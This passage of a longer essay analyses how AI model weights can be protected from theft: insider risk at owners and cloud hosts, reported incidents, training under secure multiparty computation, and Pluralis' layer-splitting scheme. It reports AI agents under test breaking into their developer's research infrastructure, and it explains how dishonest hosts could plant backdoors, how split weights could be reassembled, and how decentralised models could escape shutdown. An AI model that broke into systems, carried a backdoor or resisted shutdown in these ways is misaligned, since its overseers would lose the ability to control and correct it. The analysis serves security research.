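Splitting should also be compared with ways of protecting weights at a host that add less overhead. If an enclave reduced the chance of theft at one host from 3% to 0.5%, the total chance of theft would be 2.5%. Splitting the weights instead would bring the total to 2.0%, but the owner would take on the enormous overhead of MPC for half a percentage point. This is probably the hardest comparison for a defender of splitting to win at present, although an owner that expected someone to break its enclaves would see it differently.

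### Whether a host's staff count as insiders

Owners' security policies partly show how seriously they take the hosts as a threat. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets security standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, models that required the ASL-3 standard had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees.

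The standard promised strong controls against basic insider risk, which it defined as the risk from an insider without access to systems that process the weights. It didn't cover sophisticated insider risk, which came from an insider who had lasting access to such systems or could request temporary access.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not meeting this standard. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that, with a senior executive's approval, a corporate espionage team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights. The standard covered corporate espionage teams, and these three companies have more reason than most to want a competitor's model.

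Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including the cloud, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said instead that the policy excluded this threat. He read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, and pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported him. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and that a company already has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. His main worry about models at that level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, rather than cloud executives.

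Habryka objected that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, where other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy defined insiders by their access to systems that process weights, a much broader group, and Karnofsky acknowledged he didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way. He said he would push for a clarification or revision.

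Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers and then discusses insiders, and the two terms are most naturally read as referring to the same people. The two sides disagreed more about whether the cloud companies are a real danger. Habryka guessed a 6% chance that at least one of the three would think it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights in this way within a year. He compared it to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which a large company took enormous legal risks for a smaller gain. The entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that it would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the chance of any of these companies having a team that spies on its own US customers was about zero.

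If Hodak is right about the companies, the split still protects against individual employees and hackers, but the host company, the most capable attacker on the host's side, is no longer a threat. If Habryka is right, an owner has to protect its weights from people who control the building, the machines and the staff. A split could do that if the companies holding the shares didn't cooperate with each other, but access rules enforced by the host can't.

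The exception also applied to Anthropic's own staff. An employee with lasting access to systems that process weights was a sophisticated insider under any reading of the definition, so version 2.2 did not require protection against the people who set the floor in the calculation. Anthropic may still have had such protection. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten policy, version 3.0, so the argument about these definitions concerns the earlier text.

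### Known incidents

Real cases could show whether owners or hosts are the bigger problem, but there are few public ones and most don't involve weights.

The clearest leak of weights came through a company that had received a copy. In January 2024, a language model called Miqu appeared online, and Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of its older models. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Like a cloud host, the customer had a usable copy that an employee could take. Splitting would stop this kind of theft, because an employee of a customer with only one share would have nothing worth posting. However, that customer also couldn't run the model by itself.

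The best-established case on the owner's side is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He stole documents about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Still, he had ordinary employee access and moved confidential files to a personal account over about a year, which is the sort of behaviour the dealer argument concerns, and splitting the weights would not have prevented it.

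In a more recent case, which has not reached a verdict, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with planting a hidden recorder in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had found the device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the room. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). He is charged with intercepting conversations, not with taking weights. In early December he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's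 *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

If the allegations are true, an engineer employed by a frontier developer was willing to spy on it, but that doesn't show he could have reached the weights. He allegedly hid a microphone behind a television, so he evidently couldn't get everything he wanted through his normal access.

The arrest prompted former employees to talk about OpenAI's security more generally. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to five people, staff had warned the company's leaders about it since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents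 can now search it.

OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that it invests heavily in defending against insiders. One source told the reporters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The report is therefore evidence of weak controls, not of a theft of weights. It makes a very low figure for OpenAI's own risk harder to believe, at least for the years before the changes, but it doesn't establish the right figure.

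Outsiders can also reach the owner's side. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology, though the hacker is not believed to have reached algorithms or training data. AI agents can be intruders too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as involving stolen credentials and evaluation data, not stolen weights.

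Most of these cases happened on the owners' side, but the only one that involved weights, the Mistral leak, happened on the hosts' side. The cases are therefore weak evidence that owners are more vulnerable, and they're little help in estimating the chance of theft at a particular company. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many owners and hosts had usable copies, for how long, and how many people could reach them, and companies don't publish this.

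Companies don't publish every incident. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it only the following year, from the *New York Times*. A host has similar reasons to keep quiet, and if nobody notices that weights were copied, the theft is never counted. Criminal charges are also a poor guide, because prosecutors bring the cases they can prove.

Even perfect reporting wouldn't help much yet. Suppose hosts had held whole copies of frontier models for a total of 20 host-years (ten hosts for two years each, say) without a theft. If the true risk were 3% a year for each host, as in the calculation above, the chance of such a clean record would still be 54%. Even at 14% a year, it would be about 5%. An owner that wants to know whether its hosts or its own staff are the bigger risk will have to look at who can reach the weights in each place.

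## Creating shares without a dealer by training under MPC

An owner worried about its own staff could try to avoid ever having the weights in one place. The hosts would create the shares together, rather than the owner splitting a finished model, so an insider at the owner would have no file to copy.

Cryptographers have created secret keys without a dealer since the early 1990s. Doing the same for an AI model means training it under MPC, which researchers have so far managed only for small models and small parts of larger ones.

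### Keys that nobody has ever known

Early work on untrustworthy dealers addressed a different problem, that a dealer might hand out bad shares. If Shamir shares don't all lie on one polynomial, different groups of hosts will recover different secrets, and the hosts may not notice until they need the secret. Verifiable secret sharing lets the hosts detect this in advance. In Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the dealer also publishes a few numbers that commit it to a single polynomial.

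The earlier example used the polynomial 13 + 5z modulo 17, with shares 1, 6 and 11. The dealer publishes 8^13 and 8^5 modulo 103, which are 30 and 14. The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 17. Host 2 raises 8 to the power of its share and gets 8^6 = 9. From the published numbers it computes 30 × 14², which is also 9 modulo 103, so its share is on the line. If the dealer had sent it 7 instead, it would have got 8^7 = 72 and could have complained.

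These numbers are small enough that anyone can try all 17 possibilities and find that 30 stands for 13, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the hidden number when the key is random and the modulus is hundreds of digits long.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. In a protocol that Torben Pedersen published in 1991, every party deals shares of a random number of its own, and the key is the sum of these numbers. Suppose three parties pick 6, 9 and 12, and hide them in the polynomials 6 + 2z, 9 + 7z and 12 + 10z modulo 17:

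| Dealt by | Random number | To party 1 | To party 2 | To party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Party 2 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| Party 3 | 12 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Each party adds the numbers in its column and keeps the sum as its share of the key. Any two parties could find the line through their sums and get the key, 10, but nobody has done so. Party 1 knows its own 6 and has one share each of the 9 and the 12, from which it can learn nothing about the total.

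The parties can use the key without knowing it. Each publishes 8 raised to the power of its random number, modulo 103, which gives 9, 76 and 81. The product of these is 93 modulo 103, the same as 8^10. The parties therefore have the public key for the private key 10, which none of them has seen.

In 1999, Rosario Gennaro, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin found a flaw in this protocol. Because the parties exclude anyone who deals bad shares, a dishonest group could use the published numbers to work out the public key with and without one of its own members, then get that member excluded if it preferred the second key. The group could make the last bit of the public key 0 three times out of four, instead of half the time. In the corrected protocol, the parties first commit to their numbers in a form that reveals nothing, and publish the values that reveal the public key only after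 the list of participants is final.

### Why weights are harder than keys

In the example, any number from 0 to 16 would have made an equally good key, so a sum of random numbers is enough. But a model with random weights produces gibberish until a long computation has adjusted the weights to fit the training data.

The hosts can create the starting weights jointly because these are random, usually drawn from a bell curve. If three hosts each draw numbers from a bell curve with a third of the usual variance and split them into shares, the sums of their numbers have the right distribution. Leaking the starting weights would do little harm, since they contain nothing that the model learns in training.

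From the first training step, the weights depend on the data, and the hosts have to compute every update under MPC. If they reconstruct the weights even once, perhaps to save a backup, whoever does it has a complete copy.

### One training step on shares

In a training step for a model with a single weight, the weight might be 3, the input 2 and the correct answer 8. The hosts hold all three numbers as shares.

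1. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, 3 × 2 = 6. This uses up one multiplication triple.
2. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. If the loss is half the squared error, the hosts need only the difference, 6 − 8 = −2, which they get by subtracting their own shares.
3. In the backward pass, the hosts work out how the loss changes with the weight. Here the result, called the gradient, is −2 × 2 = −4, which takes a second multiplication.
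4. In the update, the hosts move the weight a fraction of that distance in the opposite direction. With a fraction of one quarter, the new weight is 3 + 1 = 4, and the next prediction will be 8.

In a model with many layers, the software records each operation of the forward pass, then goes backwards through the record to find the gradient for every weight. *HawkEye* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that calculates how much traffic this will cause without running the training. This is possible because a secure program has to perform the same operations whatever the data are; otherwise, the hosts could learn something from its timing or messages.

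The division by four in the last step is harder than it looks. The hosts store fractions as scaled-up whole numbers, so the product of two fractions has twice as many fractional digits as it should. The hosts must cut off the excess after every multiplication, a step called truncation.

Each host can divide its own share without communicating with the other, but the result is sometimes wrong. Suppose two hosts hold 700 and 340 as shares of 40 modulo 1,000, and need to divide 40 by 10. Host 2 treats its share as a negative number, 340 − 1,000 = −660. The hosts divide separately and get 70 and −66, which add up to the correct answer, 4. But 25 and 15 are also shares of 40. With these shares, host 2 treats its share as 15 − 1,000 = −985, and the hosts get 2 and −98 after rounding toward zero, which add up to −96 instead of 4.

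The method fails when host 1's random share is no bigger than the secret. The chance of this is about 4% here, and would be about 40% if the secret were 400. With 64-bit shares, *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance at about one in two billion for a product of size 1, and proportionally more for larger products. A training step truncates millions of values, and each failure shifts the result by about four billion.

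Most of the traffic comes from nonlinear functions. Xie and colleagues measured a training step built from standard MPC methods and found that matrix multiplication caused only 9% of the traffic, while three nonlinear functions caused nearly all the rest. The 9% is low partly because most of the weights in their system are public, and hosts can multiply a share by a public number without sending anything. If the weights were secret, the hosts would have to exchange messages for those multiplications.

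One of the three functions is GELU, which returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. For inputs between −4 and 4, the hosts can replace it with a polynomial, computed by multiplying and adding. But they must also find out, without seeing the input, whether it lies in that range and whether it is negative. To compare numbers, they convert their shares into shares of individual bits, and a full comparison takes 432 bytes of messages per host. Xie and colleagues cut this to 192 bytes by comparing shortened numbers, since a small mistake near the boundary hardly changes the answer.

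Updating the weights adds further computation. This system uses Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. The hosts have to compute that square root and division under MPC for every weight they train.

These running averages also make a truncation failure much more damaging in training than when a finished model answers questions, where it spoils only one answer. During training, the wrong number enters the averages and distorts every later update. Xie and colleagues therefore have the hosts check whether any part of the gradient is implausibly large. The check produces a secret bit, 1 for a normal step and 0 for a corrupted one, and the hosts multiply the update by it. A corrupted step then changes nothing, and no host learns which steps were corrupted.

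On one task, this check raised accuracy from 52.7%, which is close to guessing, to 65.7%. But the hosts discarded about 10% of steps when the texts averaged 17 tokens, and about half when they averaged 100. If every further 100 tokens halved the chance of a clean step, only about one step in a thousand would be usable with texts of 1,000 tokens. Training on long texts would need exact truncation, which requires additional messages for every multiplication.

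### What researchers have trained

Most published systems train only a small part of an existing model. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned nine language models with 12 million to 355 million weights each, but froze almost all of these weights and gave every participant a copy of the frozen ones. It trained only the last layers, which turn the model's output into an answer such as "positive" or "negative". In BERT-large, these layers hold about a million of the 340 million weights.

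In PriFFT, a central server acts as the dealer. It starts each round with the complete trainable weights, splits them into shares for the participants who supply data, and updates the weights itself once it has the combined gradients. This hides the weights from the participants, but an insider at the server could copy them in any round.

Xie and colleagues went further and ran the whole training step on shares, including the backward pass and the update. Their model was RoBERTa-large, from 2019, whose 355 million weights were public. The hosts trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's last eight layers. The adapter has about 131,000 weights, going by the dimensions given. The hosts reveal the finished adapter to its owner, but they could keep it in shares instead, so this is the closest of these systems to training without a dealer. It still needs a dealer to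 supply randomness, and that dealer must not collude with either host.

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-large under MPC, but only as a baseline for a more efficient method. It is one of the largest runs to train every weight this way. With texts of 512 tokens, one step took about ten minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic on a fast local network. The backward pass and update took 73% of the time. In Xie and colleagues' system, the backward pass adds only about a seventh to the traffic of the forward pass, because it multiplies by public weights and reuses saved values. An owner that kept all its weights secret would lose the savings from public weights.

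The less demanding method in *SecP-Tuning* leaves out the backward pass. The person supplying the data tries many small changes to the model's input and keeps those that improve the answers. The weights don't change, so this method can't create a new model.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the traffic between hosts by letting a single server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it requires far more computation. *SILENZIO* (Sander and Eisenbarth, 2025) uses it to train small networks on one server, without assuming that several companies won't collude. However, the client holds the key that decrypts the trained weights, so an insider who gets the key and the encrypted weights gets the model. Since a decryption key is random, several parties could generate it jointly, much as in the example above. They would then rely on each other not to collude, as hosts with shares do.

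Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, used encrypted training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Moving the work from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip cut the time for 100 updates from about four hours to five minutes.

The table gives one result from each system. The first three are for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and the last is for recognising digits.

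| System | Weights in training | Time | Traffic | Accuracy | Accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | About 1 million of 340 million | 1 second per batch of 64 | 87 MB per batch | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | About 131,000, added to 355 million | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB per host | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| *SecP-Tuning*, full fine-tuning | All 355 million | 66 hours | 67 TB | 87.8% | Not given |
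| Mihara | All of a small network | 49 minutes | None between hosts | 90.35% | 90.41% |

Accuracy is not the main obstacle, at least for these easy tasks, but the 2.5 hours and 66 hours were for fine-tuning on only 32 film reviews.

### How far this is from a frontier model

If a training run normally takes 90 days and MPC makes it a hundred times slower, it would take 9,000 days, or about 25 years. The model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

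The hundredfold slowdown is an assumption, and the real slowdown is probably larger. A training step like that of Xie and colleagues takes less than a trillion additions and multiplications without MPC. Their A100 chips can do at most about 300 trillion a second, so even with large overheads an ordinary step shouldn't take more than about 0.2 seconds. Under MPC, it took 60 seconds on a local network, about 300 times as long. It took 664 seconds on a slower network with a 40-millisecond delay, which is more like the connection between hosts in different cities. With a 300-fold slowdown, the 90-day run would take 74 years.

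More chips would speed up the computation but wouldn't reduce the amount of data sent. Excluding the update, each of these steps sent about 40 megabytes per token of text. Large models train on about ten trillion tokens. At the $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues use, sending that data would cost about $8 billion, for only eight layers of a 2019 model whose main weights aren't secret. A large company could pay less per gigabyte by laying its own cables, but a frontier model would need to send far more data per token.

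Homomorphic encryption may have better prospects than MPC in the long run. Huang and colleagues compared the two for running trained models, and they expect new hardware to favour homomorphic encryption because computing speeds improve faster than network speeds.

A developer could compromise by training most of the model normally and doing only the last stage under MPC, roughly as PriFFT and VeilTune do. This makes sense for a company whose secret is a small adapter on top of somebody else's public model. It would help a frontier developer much less, because the developer would still have a whole copy of the model from before the last stage. An insider who stole that copy would miss only what the last stage added.

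### What an attacker could still do

If MPC became efficient enough for a developer to train a whole frontier model this way, no one at the owner or the hosts would have a complete copy of the weights, so a single insider could no longer steal them. There would still be other ways to attack the model.

The hosts could tamper with the training. Most systems assume semi-honest hosts, often on the grounds that an established company wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest host may run little risk of discovery. Such a host can't read the numbers it computes on, but it can add errors of its choice to some of the results, which is enough to steer the training.

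In the experiments, a host could plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain signal appears in the input. The model's accuracy on normal inputs fell by no more than 4%, so a tester could easily miss the change. Other attacks made it easier to tell which examples the model had trained on. The host could also recover whole training images, but only by ruining the model, which anyone would notice.

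These models were small, with at most two layers, and Jagielski and colleagues simulated the protocols instead of running them. A language model might be harder to steer, but its developer would also find it harder to spot tampering than in ordinary training, where engineers can inspect the weights and gradients when something seems wrong. In VeilTune, the hosts discard up to half the steps and nobody knows which, so a host that deliberately spoiled additional steps would be hard to catch. Protocols that detect dishonest hosts would slow training further.

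Tampering can also threaten the weights directly. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dishonest user added the same kind of errors while a model answered queries, then used the answers to steal the server's weights.

A second way to get the weights is to change the training program. MPC hides everything except the values the program reveals, and revealing a value is a basic operation in any such system. VeilTune's program ends by revealing the adapter to its owner. Someone who could change the program on enough hosts could make it reveal all the weights to an outsider, and the protocol would run the changed program correctly. Whether the hosts would notice depends on who controls the code they run.

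Even a program that works as intended may reveal too much. Engineers like to monitor training by looking at the model's outputs, and Xie and colleagues found that these can be enough to copy an adapter. They attacked three earlier systems, including *SecP-Tuning*, that show such outputs to the party supplying the data. On their hardest task, values from a single training step let that party build a copy that agreed with the real adapter on up to 93% of test questions, compared with 72% for a model it trained alone on its own data. The attacker already had all the other weights in the model, so copying a whole frontier model from a few outputs would be far harder. Still, an owner that wants to keep the weights from its own engineers has to limit what they can see during training, which makes mistakes harder to find and fix.

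Finally, someone with the training data and code could train another model. Its weights would differ because it would start from different random numbers, but it should be about as capable. This is much harder than stealing a file because the thief has to pay for a frontier training run. A rival developer or a government might manage that, but an engineer acting alone couldn't. The thief would also finish much sooner, since ordinary training would take 90 days, and the MPC run in the example would be 1% complete by then.

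The owner could protect the data by secret-sharing it as well. That works when, for example, several hospitals each contribute their own records and no one has all of them. But a frontier developer collects and filters most of its data itself, so it would have the whole dataset before any host received a share.

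## Training a model in pieces that no participant can assemble

Training a frontier model under MPC could take decades. Pluralis Research, a company that trains language models over the internet, proposes a method with far less overhead. It divides an untrained model into groups of layers and gives each group to different participants, who train those layers and later serve them. If nobody ever brings the groups together, nobody holds the finished model, so no dealer is needed to split it.

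The proposal has less overhead because it doesn't hide the pieces from the participants who hold them. A participant with layers 5 to 8 has the real weights of those layers and can read, copy or sell them. While 15 of 16 additive shares reveal nothing about the model, someone with 15 of 16 groups of layers has most of it and could try to train the missing group while keeping the rest fixed.

### Why Pluralis wants to keep the model in pieces

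Pluralis is worried that participants, rather than its own engineers, might steal the model. Its founder, Long, proposes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that people who contribute computing power should own part of the model and earn money when others use it. He calls this Protocol Learning and argues that such incentives could attract far more hardware than any one company owns. His example is Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts.

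But a participant who got all the weights could run the model more cheaply in a data centre, and a stake in the original would then be worth little. Long therefore wants it to take more computing power to extract a usable model than to train one from scratch. Most other projects that train models over the internet give every participant a complete copy of the model. He recalls on the Pluralis blog that when he started the project in December 2023, people often asked why anyone would want to split the weights.

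Pipeline parallelism, which ordinary data centres also use, splits the model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers. Each stage passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. In training, gradients travel back through the stages, and each participant updates its own weights. Every stage starts from random weights, so nobody needs a whole model even at the beginning.

All of this is fast, ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Outside contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, joined and left throughout, but the run still achieved 63% of the efficiency of a data centre with H100 chips.

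### Making old pieces useless

An attacker with too few machines to hold every stage at once can still collect them all by repeatedly leaving, rejoining under a new name, and receiving a different stage. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, call this a piecewise Sybil attack (in a Sybil attack, one party poses as many). They counter it by continually changing the weights so that pieces from different times don't fit together.

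At regular intervals, each pair of neighbouring stages changes its weights together. The first stage picks a random invertible matrix T and multiplies its outgoing weights by T, and the second stage multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse. Both then delete T. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before.

Suppose each stage is a single two-by-two matrix, and T has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The input is (1, 1), so multiplying it by the first stage's matrix adds that matrix's two rows.

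| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First stage's matrix | (1, 2) and (2, 0) | (4, 3) and (4, 2) |
| Activations passed on | (3, 2) | (8, 5) |
| Second stage's matrix | (1, 3) and (2, 1) | (−1, 2) and (3, −1) |
| Output | (7, 11) | (7, 11) |

A thief who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 3 × (−1, 2) + 2 × (3, −1) = (3, 4), which is wrong. The thief needs T to make the two stages compatible. After several changes, the thief needs the product of all the matrices applied in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

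Real stages have many layers with nonlinear steps inside, but only the weights that touch the boundaries between layers have to change. Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, which, unlike the T in the example, rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. This keeps rounding errors small even after thousands of changes.

### The odds of collecting every stage

Long and colleagues estimate the attacker's chances from four numbers: the number of stages S, the number of copies R of each stage that run in parallel, the fraction p of all machines that the attacker controls, and the number of time steps T that the attack lasts. Each change of the weights starts a new time step. T no longer refers to the matrix.

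Without the changes, the attacker's chance of getting a particular stage in one step is about pR, and over T steps it is about pRT. The attacker needs all S stages, so its chance of success is about

(pRT)^S

With the changes, the attacker needs all the stages at nearly the same time. A participant who helps with a change knows the matrix used for it and can keep it instead of deleting it. The attacker can therefore convert a piece by one step, which lets it combine pieces from three consecutive steps. Its chance of getting a particular stage in three steps is about 3pR, and there are T − 2 such periods, so its overall chance is about

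(T − 2)(3pR)^S

If an attacker has one machine in a thousand (p = 0.001) and each of the 16 stages has ten copies, the first approximation reaches 1 by T = 100. This overstates the risk, because the approximation holds only while pRT is small. The exact formula gives 0.07% at 100 steps, but about 50% at 316 and over 99.9% at 1,000. If the weights change every 30 seconds, 316 steps take less than three hours. With the changes, the chance is only about 4 in 10^19 after a million steps, which take nearly a year.

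The second formula relies on the skip connections in transformers, the standard design for language models. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so at least one matrix in each stage depends on the random matrices at both of the stage's boundaries. Long and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't match the stages two at a time and needs all of them within the same three steps. For networks without skip connections, they give a much weaker formula, ((T − 2)(3pR)²)^(S − 1), because the attacker only has to obtain each pair of neighbouring stages together at some point.

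However, an attacker who sees the same stage twice can get around this. In the example, the second row of the first stage changes from (2, 0) to (4, 2), which is twice the first row of T, so the first row of T is (2, 1). The first row of the stage changes from (1, 2) to (4, 3), which is the first row of T plus twice the second, so the second row of T is (1, 1). The attacker can recover the bridge matrix between the two versions this way, however many times the stage changed between them.

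An attacker who catches stages 1 and 2 together on Monday and stages 2 and 3 together on Friday has two versions of stage 2, and can use them to convert one pair to fit the other, including the skip connections. Catching each pair of neighbours once is therefore enough, so the weaker formula applies to transformers too. With the same numbers, the exact version of that formula gives the attacker even odds after about 3,500 steps, or 30 hours. This applies to a finished model in use. During training, the weights also change for other reasons, so the match would only be approximate.

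These figures assume that the protocol reassigns every place at random in every step. Long and colleagues recommend stricter rules, under which machines keep the stage they first get, newcomers wait two steps before taking part, and those who have waited longest go first. These rules would make it much harder for an attacker to get neighbouring stages together, but security would then depend less on the random matrices and more on whoever enforces the rules.

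Activations can also reveal the bridge matrix. In the example, the same input produces (3, 2) before the change and (8, 5) after it, and two such pairs from different inputs are usually enough to work out T. Long and colleagues reply that an attacker is very unlikely to receive the same input both before and after the change. The attacker could force a match by sending invented activations from an earlier stage, but the protocol could compare each machine's output with that of other copies of its stage and expel a machine whose output differs.

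### What the experiments found

Long and colleagues had already presented the method and its main results at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They first checked whether rounding errors build up. With 32-bit weights, 10,000 changes to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B (open models with about half a billion and a billion weights) raised perplexity by less than 0.01. With 16-bit weights, which are more common, the errors eventually ruined the models. The remedy was to keep a more precise copy on disk, apply each change to that copy and round it again for the graphics chip.

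For Llama 3.2 1B, changing the weights every 30 seconds added 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to graphics memory use. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, changing the weights every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. With orthogonal matrices, the final loss was within 0.01 of that in ordinary training.

To test whether a thief could repair mismatched pieces, the team treated every layer of a Llama 3.2 1B model as a separate stage and joined layers from different times. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model to that level from scratch. For a stricter target of 17, it took about 80%.

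Long and colleagues regard even 10% as beyond the reach of individual attackers. That is probably right for a large model, although a rival developer could manage it. The 60% figure applies only to attacks that retrain the joined-up model. A thief who could calculate the bridge matrices, for example from two versions of each stage, wouldn't need to retrain anything.

The tests were also small, with Long and colleagues simulating the whole system on a single machine, using models of up to roughly a billion weights. They didn't test side channels, and real networks could make the overhead higher. They assume that most participants are honest. If the attacker in the earlier example had 3% of the machines instead of 0.1%, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding after about 2,500 steps, or 21 hours, even by the exact form of the stronger formula.

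### Whether this removes the dealer

If many independent participants train the stages, no one ever has the whole model, and the first premise of the dealer argument is false. But one company that runs every stage can copy them all at the same time step, when they fit together, so it doesn't need to rejoin under false names or find a bridge matrix.

Pluralis was in this position when it trained Pluralis-8B. The model had seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last itself, and outside contributors could join only the middle five. Pluralis' machines averaged the weights of each stage's copies and regularly saved the results to cloud storage. Pluralis therefore had all seven stages, although Avraham and colleagues present Agora as a system in which no single party ever has the full weights. They acknowledge that this run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". An insider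 with access to the storage would have been in much the same position as an engineer at any other AI company.

Outside contributors also supplied only a small part of the computing power in May 2026, when the run's public dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, showed Pluralis' own share as 92%.

Pluralis doesn't seem to have used the random matrices in this run either. It trained the model with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Long and colleagues avoid both optimizers because squaring the gradients for the running average removes their signs, and without the signs the average can't be converted when the weights change. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also omits the method from its list of the research behind the system.

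Some of the dependence on Pluralis may be temporary. In September 2026, Pluralis tested a new version on a model with 13 billion weights. In this version, the machines passed activations directly to each other instead of through central coordinating programs. A later version could also let outsiders run the first and last stages and average the weights.

Assigning stages is harder to decentralise. In the Pluralis-8B run, a single service, the Authorizer, admitted machines and chose their stages. Whoever controls such a service can put their own machines in every stage. Participants could instead draw the assignments at random together, much as they can create a key without a dealer. But they would still have to know who owns each machine, because a company that secretly supplied most of them would get machines in every stage by chance.

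A frontier developer could instead rent the machines for each stage from a different hosting company. A rogue administrator at one host would then get only some of the layers. This would be far cheaper than MPC, but it would not protect against the developer's own staff if they could log in to every host's machines.

### A model that nobody can inspect or withdraw

If the scheme worked as intended, someone who suspected that a model was dangerous couldn't examine its weights as a whole, and no single company could shut it down. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme rules out some safety evaluations, such as checking the activations for unwanted correlations, and warn that it could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown.

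Long calls the difficulty of shutting down such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of Protocol Learning. A few people can order a data centre to cut the power, but a model spread over many participants keeps running as long as enough of them stay online. Participants would lose income by leaving, and new ones could replace those who left. Long also worries that a sufficiently persuasive model could recruit more computing power for itself.

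He replies that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders would know more about how the model was made than they do about today's commercial models. Nobody could take the weights and privately remove the safeguards, because changing the model would require the agreement of many participants. Long and colleagues add that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements for outsiders to check.

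These measures would help with problems that show up in the model's answers or its training data. They are a poor substitute for examining the weights if a model behaves well only while people are watching. Shared control could also fail when a shutdown is needed, since the people who would have to agree to it earn money from keeping the model running.

Long suggests that, as an emergency measure, outsiders could repeatedly join a dangerous training run and submit bad gradients until they ruined the model. This would work only while the protocol was bad at detecting false work, and it wouldn't stop a finished model. The documentation for Pluralis' *Agora* lists defences against disruptive participants as future work, so sabotage may be feasible for now. The documentation also says that training should continue, more slowly, even if a government suddenly revoked contracts for cloud computing.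 Long writes that if digital sabotage stopped working, the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communication networks.

Participants who wanted to inspect the model could still agree to pool one copy of every stage from the same time step. The pieces would fit together, and researchers could examine the weights as they would any others. But someone would then have a whole copy, and the participants would have to trust that person or organisation not to keep it.

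## Whether the owner can give up or confine its whole copies

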